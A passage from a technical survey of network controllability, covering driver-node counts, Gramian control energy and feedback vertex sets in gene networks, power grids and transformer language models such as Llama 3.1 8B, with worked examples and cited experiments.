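The theorem also assumes that new signals can arrive at every step. Setting all 12 units of the 4-3-3-2 network at once requires changing its four input signals over time, so that the last layer responds to an earlier set of signals while the first hidden layer receives a later one. In ordinary use, the network gets one set of four numbers per run, and those can control at most four of the 12 dimensions.

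(Real units are nonlinear, which changes the theory less than one might expect if their activation function can be inverted. Sun, Ching and colleagues (2026), in *On the Observability and Controllability of Leaky-ReLU Networks*, studied units that leave positive values alone and shrink negative ones. For any value such a unit should take, one can calculate the incoming sum that produces it. They proved that the smallest sufficient set of control nodes lies between 1 and a maximum that depends on how many arrows leave each node, and that both extremes occur. With 1,000 nodes, at most 100 arrows leaving each, and no group of nodes cut off from the others' signals, this range is 1 to 990. The upper bound doesn't extend to activation functions such as tanh, whose output always stays between −1 and 1 and so can't reach a target of 3.)

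### Residual connections

The driver count in a transformer depends on how nodes are defined, because residual connections carry the stream unchanged past each layer.

For simplicity, this count for Llama 3.1 8B leaves out attention. One option is to treat the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream as new nodes at every layer, with 14,336 neurons between one set and the next. The width then increases by 10,240 in each of the 32 layers, so the network needs 4,096 + 32 × 10,240 = 331,776 driver nodes. The residual connections don't reduce this number because they lead from one copy of the stream to the next, where the nodes already have enough partners among the neurons. The nodes left without partners in each layer are neurons.

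The other option is to treat each number in the stream as one node whose value changes from layer to layer, which is how the control calculations in the first section define the state. A residual connection then runs from a node to itself, so every node can pair with itself, and the number of driver nodes N_D for the same model falls from about 332,000 to 1.

The figure of one is also uncertain because the theorem requires free weights, while the residual connections all have a weight of exactly 1. These are the identical self-loops that, according to Liu and Barabási, leave the count unchanged. For example, suppose a stream of four numbers passes repeatedly through a layer with a single neuron, which reads all four numbers and writes to all four. Every entry of A is nonzero, so the matching gives N_D = 1. But the layer preserves a push along any direction b and can only add to it along the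 neuron's output direction, so one signal reaches at most two dimensions. Each extra signal adds at most one more, so controlling all four takes three signals. The eigenvalue method also gives three, because the three independent directions that the neuron doesn't read pass through the layer unchanged.

Llama's layers have more neurons than the stream has numbers, so this failure is less likely there. A single input might well satisfy the theorem, but it would need at least 4,096 steps to reach every state, and the model has only 32 layers.

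### The limit set by depth

This limit follows from the linearised model in the first section. Suppose that m scalar inputs enter before each layer, along the m columns of a matrix V(ℓ). Starting from the ordinary run, the change in the stream after L layers is

A(L)V(L)u(L) + A(L)A(L−1)V(L−1)u(L−1) + … + A(L)⋯A(1)V(1)u(1)

Each of the L terms is a mixture of m columns. The total change is therefore a mixture of mL columns, which can't span more than mL dimensions. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, write the corresponding matrix for a system whose A stays the same, where τ steps with m inputs give mτ columns. For a state of n numbers, full control requires

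mL ≥ n

With n = 4,096 and L = 32, m must be at least 128, and for GPT-2-large at least 36. The required m may be higher, since some of the columns may be mixtures of others. These bounds hold for any weights and any choice of directions, within the range where the linear approximation is good.

Inputs at 128 places per layer amount to 128 × 32 = 4,096 separately chosen numbers for each run, as many as the state contains. Spreading the inputs over depth reduces the number needed at each layer but not the total. Ordinary steering is more limited because it often applies one fixed vector. Even if someone adds that vector at every layer with the same strength, they choose only one number, so the final state can move along only one line.

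This matters much less for the goals in the previous section. By the same argument, controlling r scores independently requires mL ≥ r. For example, three independent scores require at least three inputs, which could be at the same layer or different layers.

A search of preprints found no driver-node count for a trained neural network. Sun and colleagues address a related question, but their results are for constructed and randomly generated networks. Work on specific networks uses the weights instead of the wiring. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) linearises a network around one input and calculates how easily the input can influence each hidden neuron and how strongly that neuron influences the output. Nettasinghe and Joseph predict the gain of a push at each layer of a language model, then use those gains to divide the effort between layers.

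## Calculating how much energy a small set of inputs needs

The methods in the previous section count inputs but don't measure control energy, which can be so large that nobody could control the network in practice. The Gramian gives the energy for any target.

### The cheapest input for a given target

A linear network that starts at zero and runs for k steps ends in the state RU. Here U is a column of all the inputs, stacked with the latest at the top, and R = [B, AB, …, Aᵏ⁻¹B] contains the blocks from Kalman's condition side by side.

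Usually many different inputs reach the same target x_f, and we want the one with the smallest sum of squares. Any part of U that R turns into zero costs energy without moving the final state, so the cheapest input has no such part. Linear algebra then guarantees that U = Rᵀz for some column z, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped. Since RU must equal x_f, it follows that RRᵀz = x_f. The matrix RRᵀ is the Gramian:

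W = RRᵀ = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + Aᵏ⁻¹BBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᵏ⁻¹

If the network is controllable in k steps, W has an inverse, so z = W⁻¹x_f and the minimum energy is

UᵀU = zᵀRRᵀz = x_fᵀ W⁻¹ x_f

If the network starts at some other state x₀, the same formula applies with x_f − Aᵏx₀ in place of x_f. The inputs need energy only to make up the difference between the target and the state the network would have reached without them.

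Take two nodes that each keep half their value at every step. A signal enters node 1, and a weak arrow leads from there to node 2:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.1x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t)

Over two steps, W has rows (1.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.01), and its inverse has rows (1, −5) and (−5, 125). The diagonal entries of the inverse give the energy needed to move each node to 1 while the other ends at 0. Reaching (1, 0) takes an energy of 1, because we can wait one step and then send a signal of 1. Reaching (0, 1) takes an energy of 125, because we have to send a signal of 10, a tenth of which reaches node 2, and then a signal of −5 to cancel what remains at node 1.

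The eigenvectors of W are the directions in which moving the state takes the least and the most energy. A move of length 1 along an eigenvector takes energy equal to 1 divided by its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalues are about 1.252 and 0.008, so the energies are 0.80 and 125.2. The low-energy direction points almost exactly along node 1 and the high-energy direction almost exactly along node 2. With an energy of 1, the reachable states fill a thin ellipse that extends 1.12 from the centre in the low-energy direction and 0.09 in the high-energy direction.

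Even with unlimited steps, the energy needed to reach (0, 1) falls only from 125 to about 42. Adding a second input, on node 2, reduces it far more. Sending a signal of 1 straight into node 2 at the last step takes an energy of 1, and spreading the effort over both steps lowers this to 0.79.

### Three scores that disagree

To compare control points, researchers usually reduce the Gramian to one number. The strictest choice is the worst-case energy, the most energy needed to reach any target at distance 1. It equals 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of W. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013) use this measure in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*.

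Average controllability is more common in neuroscience, and its name is misleading. The average energy over random targets at distance 1 is the trace of W⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by the number of nodes n. But *Sex differences in network controllability as a predictor of executive function* (2018), after explaining this, computes the trace of W itself. The two are related by an inequality that Pasqualetti and colleagues give,

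Trace(W⁻¹)/n ≥ n/Trace(W)

which can be very loose. In the two-node example, the right side is 1.6 and the true average energy is 63.

The trace of W is the sum of the squares of all the nodes' values at every step after a single pulse of size 1 enters one node. Average controllability is therefore high for nodes whose pulses cause a large and lasting response, even if the response always goes in the same direction.

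Modal controllability starts from the eigenvectors of A, which are patterns of activity that keep their shape while shrinking by a fixed factor λ at each step. In a symmetric network, where connections are equally strong in both directions, node i gets the score

φᵢ = Σⱼ (1 − λⱼ²)vᵢⱼ²

where vᵢⱼ is node i's entry in pattern j. This rewards nodes that take part in patterns that fade quickly, which are hard to build up because earlier pushes are soon lost.

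For a stable symmetric network with unlimited time, the trace of W works out to

Σⱼ vᵢⱼ² / (1 − λⱼ²)

Average and modal controllability use the same weights vᵢⱼ², which add up to 1 for each node. Modal controllability is the weighted average of 1 − λⱼ², and average controllability is the weighted average of the reciprocals, 1/(1 − λⱼ²). A node with most of its weight on slowly fading patterns scores high on average controllability and low on modal controllability, so opposite rankings follow largely from the definitions.

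Consider three nodes in a row, with connections of strength 0.5 in both directions between neighbours and unlimited time:

| Signal enters at | Average controllability | Modal controllability | Worst-case energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The middle node | 2.0 | 0.50 | Infinite |
| Either end node | 1.5 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The node with the highest average controllability can't control the network, because its signal always reaches both ends equally. Pasqualetti and colleagues warn that maximising the trace doesn't ensure controllability and often yields nodes that perform poorly in the worst case.

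Modal controllability does better here but also has a flaw. For a symmetric network, the formula simplifies to 1 minus the sum of the squares of the node's own connection strengths. A node with no connections therefore gets the highest possible score, 1, even though it can control only itself.

This also explains a result from brain scans. Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2014), in *Controllability Of Brain Networks*, ranked 234 regions of the human brain and found that a region's number of connections had a correlation of 0.91 with its average controllability and −0.99 with its modal controllability. We would expect a correlation near −1 if modal controllability depended only on a region's own connections.

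*Benchmarking measures of network controllability on canonical graph models* (Wu-Yan, Betzel and colleagues, 2018) found the same opposition when comparing nodes in all eight kinds of artificial network it tested, but when it compared whole networks, the correlation could be positive, negative or absent. The link to the number of connections is also less general than the brain result suggests. *A new perspective on brain stimulation interventions* (2025) found that regions with more connections had lower average controllability in a 400-region model, possibly because many of the model's connections were negative. Trained neural networks also have many negative weights and are not symmetric, so there is little reason to expect their hubs to score well.

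### How fast the energy grows

Pasqualetti and colleagues give a simple example of a network that can be controlled in theory but takes too much energy to control in practice. The network is a chain of n nodes joined by arrows of strength ½, with one input at the first node. The signal halves at every arrow, so producing a value of 1 at the last node takes an input of 2ⁿ⁻¹, which has an energy of 4ⁿ⁻¹. That energy is 262,144 for ten nodes and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 50.

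They also prove a limit for every stable symmetric network. If m of the n nodes receive independent signals, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of A in absolute value, then

worst-case energy ≥ (1 − λ²) / λ^(2(⌈n/m⌉ − 1))

where ⌈n/m⌉ is n/m rounded up. The limit arises because m inputs need at least n/m steps to cover all n dimensions, as with a transformer's layers. By then, the oldest signals have faded by a factor of λ at every step. For a network of 1,000 nodes with λ = 0.9, the limit gives:

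| Nodes with their own signal | Worst-case energy is at least |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 10 | 220 million |
| 20 | 5,800 |
| 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.3 |

If the number of inputs stays fixed, the worst-case energy grows exponentially with the number of nodes, n. Keeping the energy constant requires a number of inputs proportional to n. This can be far more than the driver-node count, which can be 1 for a network of any size.

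Yan and colleagues (2015) found a similar law for stable networks with two-way connections and unlimited time. The maximum energy grows roughly as e^N when one of N nodes is a driver and as e^(N/N_D) when N_D of them are. When every node is a driver, it grows more slowly than N. With a single driver, the energy needed to move the state in different directions varied by more than a hundred orders of magnitude in their real and model networks.

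The results are more encouraging for the directions that need little energy. The energies fall into about N/N_D bands, each far higher than the last, and the lowest band contains N_D directions. Ten inputs therefore give roughly ten directions in which the network is fairly easy to move, which may be enough for someone who needs to move it in only a few.

Shortening the time available has an even larger effect. In *Controlling complex networks*, Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012) derived how the energy needed to control a network with one driver node depends on the time allowed. When time is short, halving it doubles the energy for the direction that needs the least. For the direction that needed the most in a 20-node network, the energy varied as about the inverse 36th power of the time, so halving the time multiplied the energy by about 70 billion. They also found that using a driver with more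 connections did not generally lower the maximum energy. A signal from a hub tends to affect the other nodes in similar ways, so moving them separately takes a lot of energy.

These laws have exceptions, and their conditions matter for neural networks. If the arrows in the chain have strength 1 instead of ½, the signal doesn't fade, and reaching any target at distance 1 takes an energy of exactly 1, however long the chain is. Ballotta and colleagues describe a less artificial case, a ring whose connections are sufficiently stronger in one direction than the other. One node can control this ring with an energy that stays bounded as the ring grows. For networks that aren't symmetric, the limit from Pasqualetti and colleagues includes an extra factor that can make it too weak to be useful, in which case the energy has to be calculated from the actual weights.

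The energy also increases exponentially with the length of the longest control chain, according to *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015). Ballotta and colleagues define this length as the greatest distance from any node to its nearest input. Adding inputs along the chain reduces the energy. In the ten-node chain with strength ½, a second input at node 6 leaves two five-node chains and cuts the worst-case energy from 262,144 to about 256.

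### When the computer can't find the input

A very small eigenvalue also makes the minimum-energy input hard to compute accurately, because the calculation requires inverting the Gramian W. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so if the smallest eigenvalue is 10²⁰ times smaller than the largest, rounding errors will be larger than the smallest eigenvalue itself.

Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, computed the lowest-energy input for random networks that a single input could control in theory. They counted a success if the final state came within a millionth of the target. The calculation always failed with few driver nodes. The success rate began to rise sharply when about 20% of the nodes were drivers, and it soon reached nearly 100%. Choosing the best-connected or worst-connected nodes as drivers instead of random ones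 made almost no difference.

Computing with more digits has limited benefit. Each extra digit lets the computer handle an eigenvalue ten times smaller, but the smallest eigenvalue shrinks exponentially as drivers are removed. Even if the input is computed with hundreds of digits, a neural network that runs in 16-bit arithmetic keeps only two or three significant digits, so it would round away the fine cancellations that input depends on.

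Kalman's test may not show that the Gramian W is nearly singular. In Sun and Motter's example, a chain in continuous time, the rank-condition matrix R is the identity, which is perfectly conditioned, yet W gets exponentially closer to singular as the chain grows. This mismatch can't occur in discrete time when R and W cover the same number of steps, because W is then RRᵀ and its eigenvalues are the squares of R's singular values.

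Gu and colleagues calculated that, for control from a single brain region, the smallest eigenvalue averaged 2.5 × 10⁻²³ and the largest was at least 1. They took the smallest eigenvalue as evidence of controllability, but *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* (Tu, Rocha and colleagues, 2017) argues that it can't be distinguished from zero. *A practical guide to methodological considerations in the controllability of structural brain networks* (Karrer, Kim and colleagues, 2019) warns that small and medium-sized sets of control nodes can cause large numerical errors, and offers a rule of thumb of keeping the error below 10⁻⁶.

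A second problem is that the lowest-energy path to a nearby target can be very long. In the two-node example, the state passes through (10, 0) on its way to (0, 1). Sun and Motter show that in continuous time, from almost any starting state, some targets require a detour that doesn't shrink however close the target is. In random networks of 100 nodes with 15 drivers, the average path to a target 0.01 away was about 100,000 long.

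They point out that this detour can invalidate a linearised calculation, because the path leaves the region where the linear approximation holds. They make an exception for a network that starts at rest at zero, where the detour shrinks in proportion to the target. The linearised language model from the first section is such a network, since its state is the departure from an ordinary run and starts at zero. But the detour can still be large relative to the target. If the two-node model were accurate only while each node stayed below 2, this path, scaled down to fit, could raise node 2 to only 0.2.

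### Asking for less

Controlling fewer quantities is often a cheaper solution than adding inputs. For outputs y = Cx, the minimum energy from zero is

y_fᵀ (CWCᵀ)⁻¹ y_f

If only node 2's final value matters in the two-node example, CWCᵀ is 0.01, and the energy needed to raise node 2 to 1 falls from 125 to 100 because node 1 no longer has to return to zero.

The energy saving can be much larger in big networks. Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2016), in *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks*, kept the inputs fixed and reduced the targets from all nodes to a random 10%. The average logarithm of the worst-case energy fell linearly, so the energy itself fell exponentially. The saving was greatest in sparse networks with very unequal numbers of connections, which also need the most energy to control completely. These were stable linear networks in which about half the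 nodes received inputs, whereas someone steering a language model would like to use only a handful. Cutting the inputs to a fifth of the nodes roughly doubled the rate at which the logarithm fell. Calculating the energies required arithmetic with 100 to 200 digits.

When the target is a single score, CWCᵀ is one number, the sum of the squared gains of all the inputs. For the two layers in the first section, with gains of 3 and 4 and a target shift of 10, the sum is 25 and the energy is 100/25 = 4, as before. Each component contributes its own squared gain regardless of the others. So as long as the linear approximation holds, the best set of any given size consists of the components with the largest gains, and we can find it without searching through combinations.

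The difficulty returns when something else has to stay fixed. Suppose a unit push on either of two neurons raises a rudeness score by 3, but raises a formality score by 1.0 for one neuron and 1.1 for the other. Pushing each neuron by −0.5 lowers rudeness by 3 at an energy of 0.5, but also lowers formality by about 1. Lowering rudeness by the same amount while keeping formality unchanged takes pushes of −11 and 10, at an energy of 221. The pushes must be this large because the two neurons differ only slightly in their effect on formality. For this task, it would be better to pair one of them with a neuron that has less effect on rudeness but a different effect on formality.

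### Fewest inputs or least energy

Giving another node its own signal adds that node's Gramian to W. This can never raise the minimum energy, because the new signal can stay at zero. Using fewer inputs therefore usually takes more energy. A search that minimises only the number of inputs tends to stop at a set that can barely control the network, where the smallest eigenvalue of W is just above zero.

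(Connecting another node to a signal already in use is different, since the two nodes can't then receive different inputs. Yan, Ren and colleagues found that adding a hub in this way can drastically increase the maximum energy.)

The first inputs added often reduce the energy needed far more than later ones, which favors small sets. In the table for 1,000 nodes, going from 1 input to 50 lowers the limit by about 90 orders of magnitude, but going from 50 to 100 lowers it only by a factor of eight. Ballotta and colleagues report a similar pattern in models of the brain with 90 regions. Inputs to about 10% of the regions, chosen so that every other region was one step away, needed about as much energy as inputs to all 90. These sets mixed regions with few, some and many connections. Starting with the hubs was inefficient because hubs mostly connect to one another and leave the outlying regions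 uncovered.

Ballotta and colleagues explain that finding the fewest nodes for reaching one particular state is harder than finding the fewest for reaching every state. The greedy search from the previous section has a guarantee only for full control. For a single target state, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set at most a power of log n times the size of the smallest one, even if it is allowed to miss the target slightly. A node can appear useless until the right second node is added, so a search that adds the most helpful node at each step may fail.

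In practice, someone has to limit either the number of layers or the energy, then minimise the other. Suppose three layers have gains of 4, 3 and 1, and the target shift is 10. A single layer is enough with an energy limit of 7, but a limit of 5 requires two layers. Even using all three requires an energy of about 3.85.

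## Switching a nonlinear network between stable states

A linear network usually drifts away from its target state as soon as the inputs stop. Many nonlinear networks have stable states that persist without input, and often the only goal is to move the network from one to another.

An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system settles into and doesn't leave on its own. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. In models of gene networks, attractors correspond to cell types, so turning a skin cell into a nerve cell means moving it from one attractor to another. This switch doesn't require full control, which would also include the ability to reach every state in between.

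With its inputs fixed, a network needs a loop to have more than one attractor. For example, two genes that switch each other on can both stay on or both stay off. A feedback vertex set is a set of nodes whose removal leaves the network with no loops. Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues proved in 2013 that controlling these nodes is enough to choose among the attractors.

### The theorem

The theorem covers networks in which each node's value changes according to

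dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(xᵢ, the values of the nodes with arrows to i)

The functions Fᵢ can be nonlinear and need not be known. They must keep the values bounded, and Fᵢ must fall as xᵢ rises, which roughly means that a node's value decays when nothing sustains it. A node that breaks this second condition by reinforcing itself is treated as having an arrow to itself, and this loop puts it in the set.

Overriding a node means forcing it to take chosen values, whatever its inputs. If every node in the feedback vertex set is overridden with the values it has in an attractor, the rest of the network converges to that attractor from any starting state. *Controlling Cell Fate Specification System by Key Genes Determined from Network Structure* (Kobayashi, Maeda and colleagues, 2018) explains why. The remaining nodes contain no loops. Those that depend only on overridden nodes each settle to a single possible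 value, then the nodes that depend on those settle, and so on. Only one final state is therefore possible, and it must be the chosen attractor, because that attractor fits the overridden values.

The original theory assumes that source nodes, which have no incoming arrows, settle into one state on their own. In a cell, a source node may stand for an outside signal that can differ from case to case. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (Zañudo, Yang and Albert) therefore adds the source nodes to the set that has to be overridden.

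This set works for every choice of the functions Fᵢ, and no part of it alone does. For a particular network, part of the set may be enough. Finding the smallest feedback vertex set is NP-hard, but fast algorithms find sets that are nearly as small.

### Two loops and one arrow

In a small example network, four nodes can each be on or off, and the arrows are 1→2, 2→1, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→3. Nodes 1 and 2 copy each other, node 4 copies node 3, and node 3 is on if node 2 or node 4 is on. If the nodes update one at a time, the network has three attractors: all off, all on, and only nodes 3 and 4 on.

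Removing nodes 1 and 3, one from each loop, leaves no loops, so they form a feedback vertex set. Holding node 1 off and node 3 on leads to the third attractor from any starting state, because node 2 copies node 1 and node 4 copies node 3. The network then stays there after both nodes are released. Some targets require holding fewer nodes; for example, holding node 1 on is enough to switch every node on.

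Under maximum matching, by contrast, the arrows 1→2, 2→1, 3→4 and 4→3 match all four nodes, so the driver-node count is 1 and the signal can enter at node 1. That would be correct for a linear network, but here no signal at node 1 can switch nodes 3 and 4 off, because they keep each other on.

The matching answer can also be too high. The earlier star with 100 leaves needs 100 driver nodes, but it has no loops, so overriding the hub is enough to reach any of its attractors. Zañudo, Yang and Albert compared the two methods on real networks, including the six in the earlier table of driver nodes:

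| Network | Driver nodes by matching | Nodes to override |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gene regulation in yeast | 96.5% | 0.9% |
| Web pages at nd.edu | 67.7% | 16.4% |
| Metabolism of *E. coli* | 38.2% | 16.1% |
| Electronic circuit | 23.2% | 12.9% |
| Trust between Slashdot users | 4.5% | 99.8% |
| Staff of a manufacturing firm | 1.3% | 87.0% |

Ranking the networks by how much control they need gives almost the reverse of the order for full control. Most yeast genes don't act on other genes, so they need separate signals under full control but follow their regulators when switching between stable states. In the firm, 887 pairs of colleagues influence each other, and each pair forms a loop, so at least one of the two has to be overridden.

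The two columns measure different things, so neither can be used to estimate the other. Matching assumes linear dynamics and allows any target state, and its signals add to what a node receives from the network. The feedback method works with nonlinear dynamics, but it can only reach attractors, and it replaces a node's value instead of adding to its input. It also has no equivalent of control energy, which measures the effort needed to steer the network.

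### Tests on gene networks

Zañudo, Yang and Albert tried the method on two published models of the genes that divide a fruit fly embryo into segments. The method identified 52 nodes to override in a differential-equation model and 14 in an on-off model. Overriding them steered both models to the normal pattern from 100 random starting states. For these models and this target, overriding 16 and 12 nodes, respectively, was enough.

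Living embryos are a harder test than computer models, in which all the arrows are known. Kobayashi and colleagues used a network of 92 factors and 328 arrows that decides which of seven tissues a sea squirt's cells become. Its smallest feedback vertex sets have five members, and they chose one consisting of four genes and a signalling pathway. They stopped the embryos' cells from dividing, so that each embryo was one large cell, and then tested all 32 combinations of raising or lowering the five factors.

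Without these changes, the embryos varied. Of 52, 19 mainly expressed a marker gene for skin, 21 mainly expressed marker genes for brain, and 3 mainly expressed a marker gene for nerve cord. The rest expressed a mix of markers or almost none. When the experimenters set all five factors, embryos given the same combination nearly always developed alike. Across 734 embryos, the combinations produced the markers of six of the seven tissues. When the experimenters left the signalling pathway alone and lowered the activity of the four genes, the embryos varied again.

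The missing tissue was muscle. In a follow-up, *Using linkage logic theory to control dynamics of a gene regulatory network*, Kobayashi, Maeda and colleagues (2021) tested whether the wiring diagram lacked an arrow by adding 3,115 possible arrows one at a time. Seventy changed the feedback vertex sets. Six of these involved genes active in future muscle cells, and a recent study had confirmed one of the predicted arrows. With that arrow, the smallest sets have six members. Raising the activity of the new member and lowering that of the other five produced muscle markers in every embryo tested. The experimenters could then produce all seven tissues, even in embryos whose cells divided normally.

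This is good evidence that the method works in a real cell, though the second study tested only seven of the 64 combinations. The method also depends heavily on the accuracy of the diagram, since one missing arrow out of more than 300 made it miss a necessary control point. Blaming a failure on a missing arrow carries some risk of circularity, because almost any failure could be explained that way, but here experimental evidence for the arrow itself makes the explanation credible.

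More recently, *CauFinder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined feedback vertex sets with gene activity data to choose targets. Silencing one chosen gene made cancer cells more sensitive to a drug, which supports the choice of that gene. The experiment doesn't test the theorem itself, because the researchers didn't override a whole feedback vertex set.

### When the full set is too large

Experimenters can usually manipulate only one to three nodes in a cell, while the feedback vertex set may have more than ten. Newby, Zañudo and Albert (2021), in *Structure-based approach to identifying small sets of driver nodes in biological networks*, looked for a way to choose a few members of this set using only the network's wiring. In four on-off models of cells, with 28 to 60 nodes and feedback vertex sets of 8 to 17, they simulated every on-off setting of every group of one to three members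 and compared the results with seven ways of scoring nodes.

The best scores came from spreading a disturbance through the network or from following random walks backwards along the arrows to see where influence starts. Counting a node's outgoing arrows did less well, and counting the loops it belongs to generally did worst.

Newby and colleagues then tested cutoffs from these four models on five others. They selected pairs that ranked in the top 17% on all three of the spreading and random-walk scores. Of 24 such pairs, 19 succeeded, meaning they scored above 0.9 out of 1 for enlarging the basin of a target attractor. With a looser cutoff, all 48 selected pairs succeeded at the easier task of driving the model away from unwanted attractors. But four of the five models were variants of two networks, one of which had already been used in setting the cutoffs.

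Their model of a type of leukaemia shows why small sets are hard to choose. The aim is to make the cancerous cells die:

| Nodes overridden | Simulations ending in cell death |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56% |
| FLIP off | 56% |
| S1P off | 100% |
| NFKB off | 90% |
| S1P off and NFKB off | 84% |
| S1P off and NFKB on | 100% |

FLIP and S1P can both belong to a feedback vertex set, but only S1P has much effect on its own. Switching off either S1P or NFKB helps, but switching off both helps less than switching off either one alone. With NFKB off, a different group of genes determines the cell's fate, and S1P has less influence over it. The two best components therefore don't necessarily make the best pair here, although they did in the linear calculations for a single score.

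Rankings based on wiring can also fail completely. In a model of DNA repair, none of the top-ranked pairs reached the target, because the most important node had the lowest scores among the single nodes whose settings could distinguish the model's attractors.

*Structure-based approach to identify driver nodes* (Newby, Zañudo and Albert, 2023) repeated the test on nine artificial networks with 100 sets of rules each. Adding information about the rules to the arrows improved the predictions only to a limited extent. This result may not carry over to neural networks, because more than 65% of the nodes in the artificial networks had fewer than three inputs, whereas a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096.

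### The case against linear rankings

In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, Gates and Rocha (2015) checked predictions from wiring against networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One has three on-off nodes and the arrows 1→2, 1→3 and 2→3. Matching predicts that node 1 controls the whole network. This was true for eight of the 64 possible sets of rules. Even among the 20 sets in which every arrow has an effect and no node is constant, it was true for only four.

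The failure concerns full control, but controlling node 1 is still enough to steer the network to every attractor under all 64 sets of rules. Because the network has no loops, holding node 1 at a fixed value makes the other two nodes settle into a state determined by that value.

In a ring of three nodes that also act on themselves, matching predicts that any single node is enough to control the network. Gates and Rocha found that one node failed to give full control in 77% of 4,096 cases. In 65% of the cases with more than one attractor, it failed to switch the network between all of them. The feedback vertex set consists of all three nodes, because each has its own loop.

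Matching selected too few driver nodes for one larger model and too many for another. For a 12-node model of cell division in yeast, it selects one driver node, but controlling that node could move the network to only about 19% of the other attractors on average. Reaching all of them took four nodes. For a 17-node model of a fruit fly cell, matching selects four nodes, but three are enough to switch between attractors.

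The theorem of Liu and colleagues is about linear networks, so these results don't contradict it, but they are evidence against using it to choose targets in a cell. Working from the exact rules instead is rarely practical for a large network. Liu and Barabási explain that an on-off network can be rewritten as a linear one, but the number of nodes grows from N to 2ᴺ, which is about 10¹⁸ for the 60-node leukaemia model.

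Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, made a broader comparison by giving two scores to each node in 43 real plant-pollinator networks and in two parts of yeast's gene network.

For the nonlinear score, they started a model ecosystem in a collapsed state, where nearly all species were extinct. They held one pollinator at a fixed abundance and gradually raised γ, the strength of the benefit that species give each other, until the whole system recovered. A pollinator that allows recovery at a lower γ is more important. If γᵢ is the recovery point with pollinator i held, its score is

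Rᵢ = (γmax − γᵢ) / (γmax − γmin)

where γmax and γmin are the highest and lowest recovery points. For genes, they used the same method with a different parameter. The linear score was the share of 1,000 randomly chosen minimum driver sets that included the node.

The two scores were negatively correlated in most of the networks. Well-connected pollinators were usually best at restoring the ecosystem but seldom appeared in driver sets. Only one of the 43 ecological networks had a strong positive correlation, and it had six pollinators. In the larger part of the yeast network, four genes appeared in more than 80% of the driver sets even though their nonlinear score was zero, meaning that holding them couldn't restore the rest.

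This is strong evidence against treating driver nodes as influential nodes, but weaker evidence against linear methods in general. Matching doesn't select nodes for their influence, so there was little reason to expect driver nodes to be good at reviving the rest of the network. A fairer test of linear methods would linearise the ecosystem around a particular state and rank species by gain, which Jiang and Lai didn't do. They also tested only one kind of nonlinear control, and they accept that linear models may give some insight in specific circumstances.

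The usual defence of linear models is that they can be accurate near an operating point. Zañudo, Yang and Albert accept that structural controllability gives sufficient conditions for controlling a nonlinear system near a steady state or a trajectory. A single node shows both the use and the limit of this. Suppose that

dx/dt = x − x³ + u

With no input u, the node has stable values at 1 and −1. Near 1, the linearised rule predicts that a constant input shifts the value by half the input's size. An input of −0.1 should move the node to 0.95, and it actually moves to about 0.946. An input of −0.5 should move it to 0.75, but it ends at −1.19, because any constant input below about −0.385 drives the node to a negative value. When the input stops, the node settles at −1 instead of returning to 1, a switch that the linear rule doesn't predict.

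Linear methods suit small adjustments within one basin, but switching between basins requires a different method. Skifstad and colleagues report that the layers of language models are close to linear locally, so the effect of a small push can be calculated. Their result doesn't show what happens over a whole answer, where each token affects the next.

### Loops in a language model

A single pass through a transformer has no loops, because arrows lead only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. The feedback vertex set is therefore empty, and only the source nodes, which are the input tokens, have to be set. The theorem here reduces to the obvious fact that the same prompt produces the same activations.

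As with driver nodes, the answer changes if we treat each number in the residual stream as one node that persists from layer to layer. Every node then feeds back into itself without decay, so all 4,096 belong to the set. But the theorem describes where a network settles after a long time under fixed rules, whereas Llama 3.1 8B stops after 32 layers, each with different weights.

Generating text adds a feedback loop, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Every loop passes through the newest token, so that token alone is a feedback vertex set, but overriding it at every step means writing the text by hand.

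Breaking every loop using only internal nodes is harder. Each of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream has its own path from the newest token to the next one through the residual connections. The set must include at least one node on each of these paths, so it needs at least 4,096 nodes. Overriding all the numbers in the stream at one layer for every new token is enough, but it replaces everything the model has calculated for that token in the layers below. No set of neurons or attention heads can break all the loops, because the residual connections bypass them.

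It is also unclear which behaviours count as attractors. If a model always picks the most likely token and has a limited context window, it has finitely many possible inputs, so an endless answer must eventually repeat itself. Strictly speaking, its only attractors are repeating text and the end of the answer. Answering in French isn't one, but it may act like one for a few hundred tokens, since French text makes further French more likely. If so, a push during the first few tokens might be enough to keep the model answering in French. Comparing a push that stops after ten tokens with one that stays on would test this.

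The theorem requires so many control points because it guarantees control for every possible set of weights. A handful of neurons may still be enough for one model and one behaviour, as S1P was for the leukaemia model, but the wiring-based scores can't identify them. In the simplified transformer used here, every neuron in a layer reads from and writes to the whole stream, so all 14,336 get the same score. Telling them apart requires the weights or experiments on the running model.

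## Placing controls in power grids and other engineered networks

Unlike biologists, power engineers usually know the equations for each part of the network and the strength of each connection. They can therefore calculate the Gramian for any proposed set of control sites instead of ranking sites by their wiring. The remaining difficulty is the number of possible sets, because a grid may have thousands of places to put an actuator, a device through which a controller acts on the network.

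### Adding one site at a time

The usual shortcut is a greedy search:

1. Choose a measure of the Gramian, such as the volume of states within reach for one unit of energy.
2. Calculate the Gramian that each candidate site would have on its own.
3. Add the site that improves the measure most. Gramians add up, so testing a candidate only takes a sum and one evaluation of the measure.
4. Repeat until the set has the required size.

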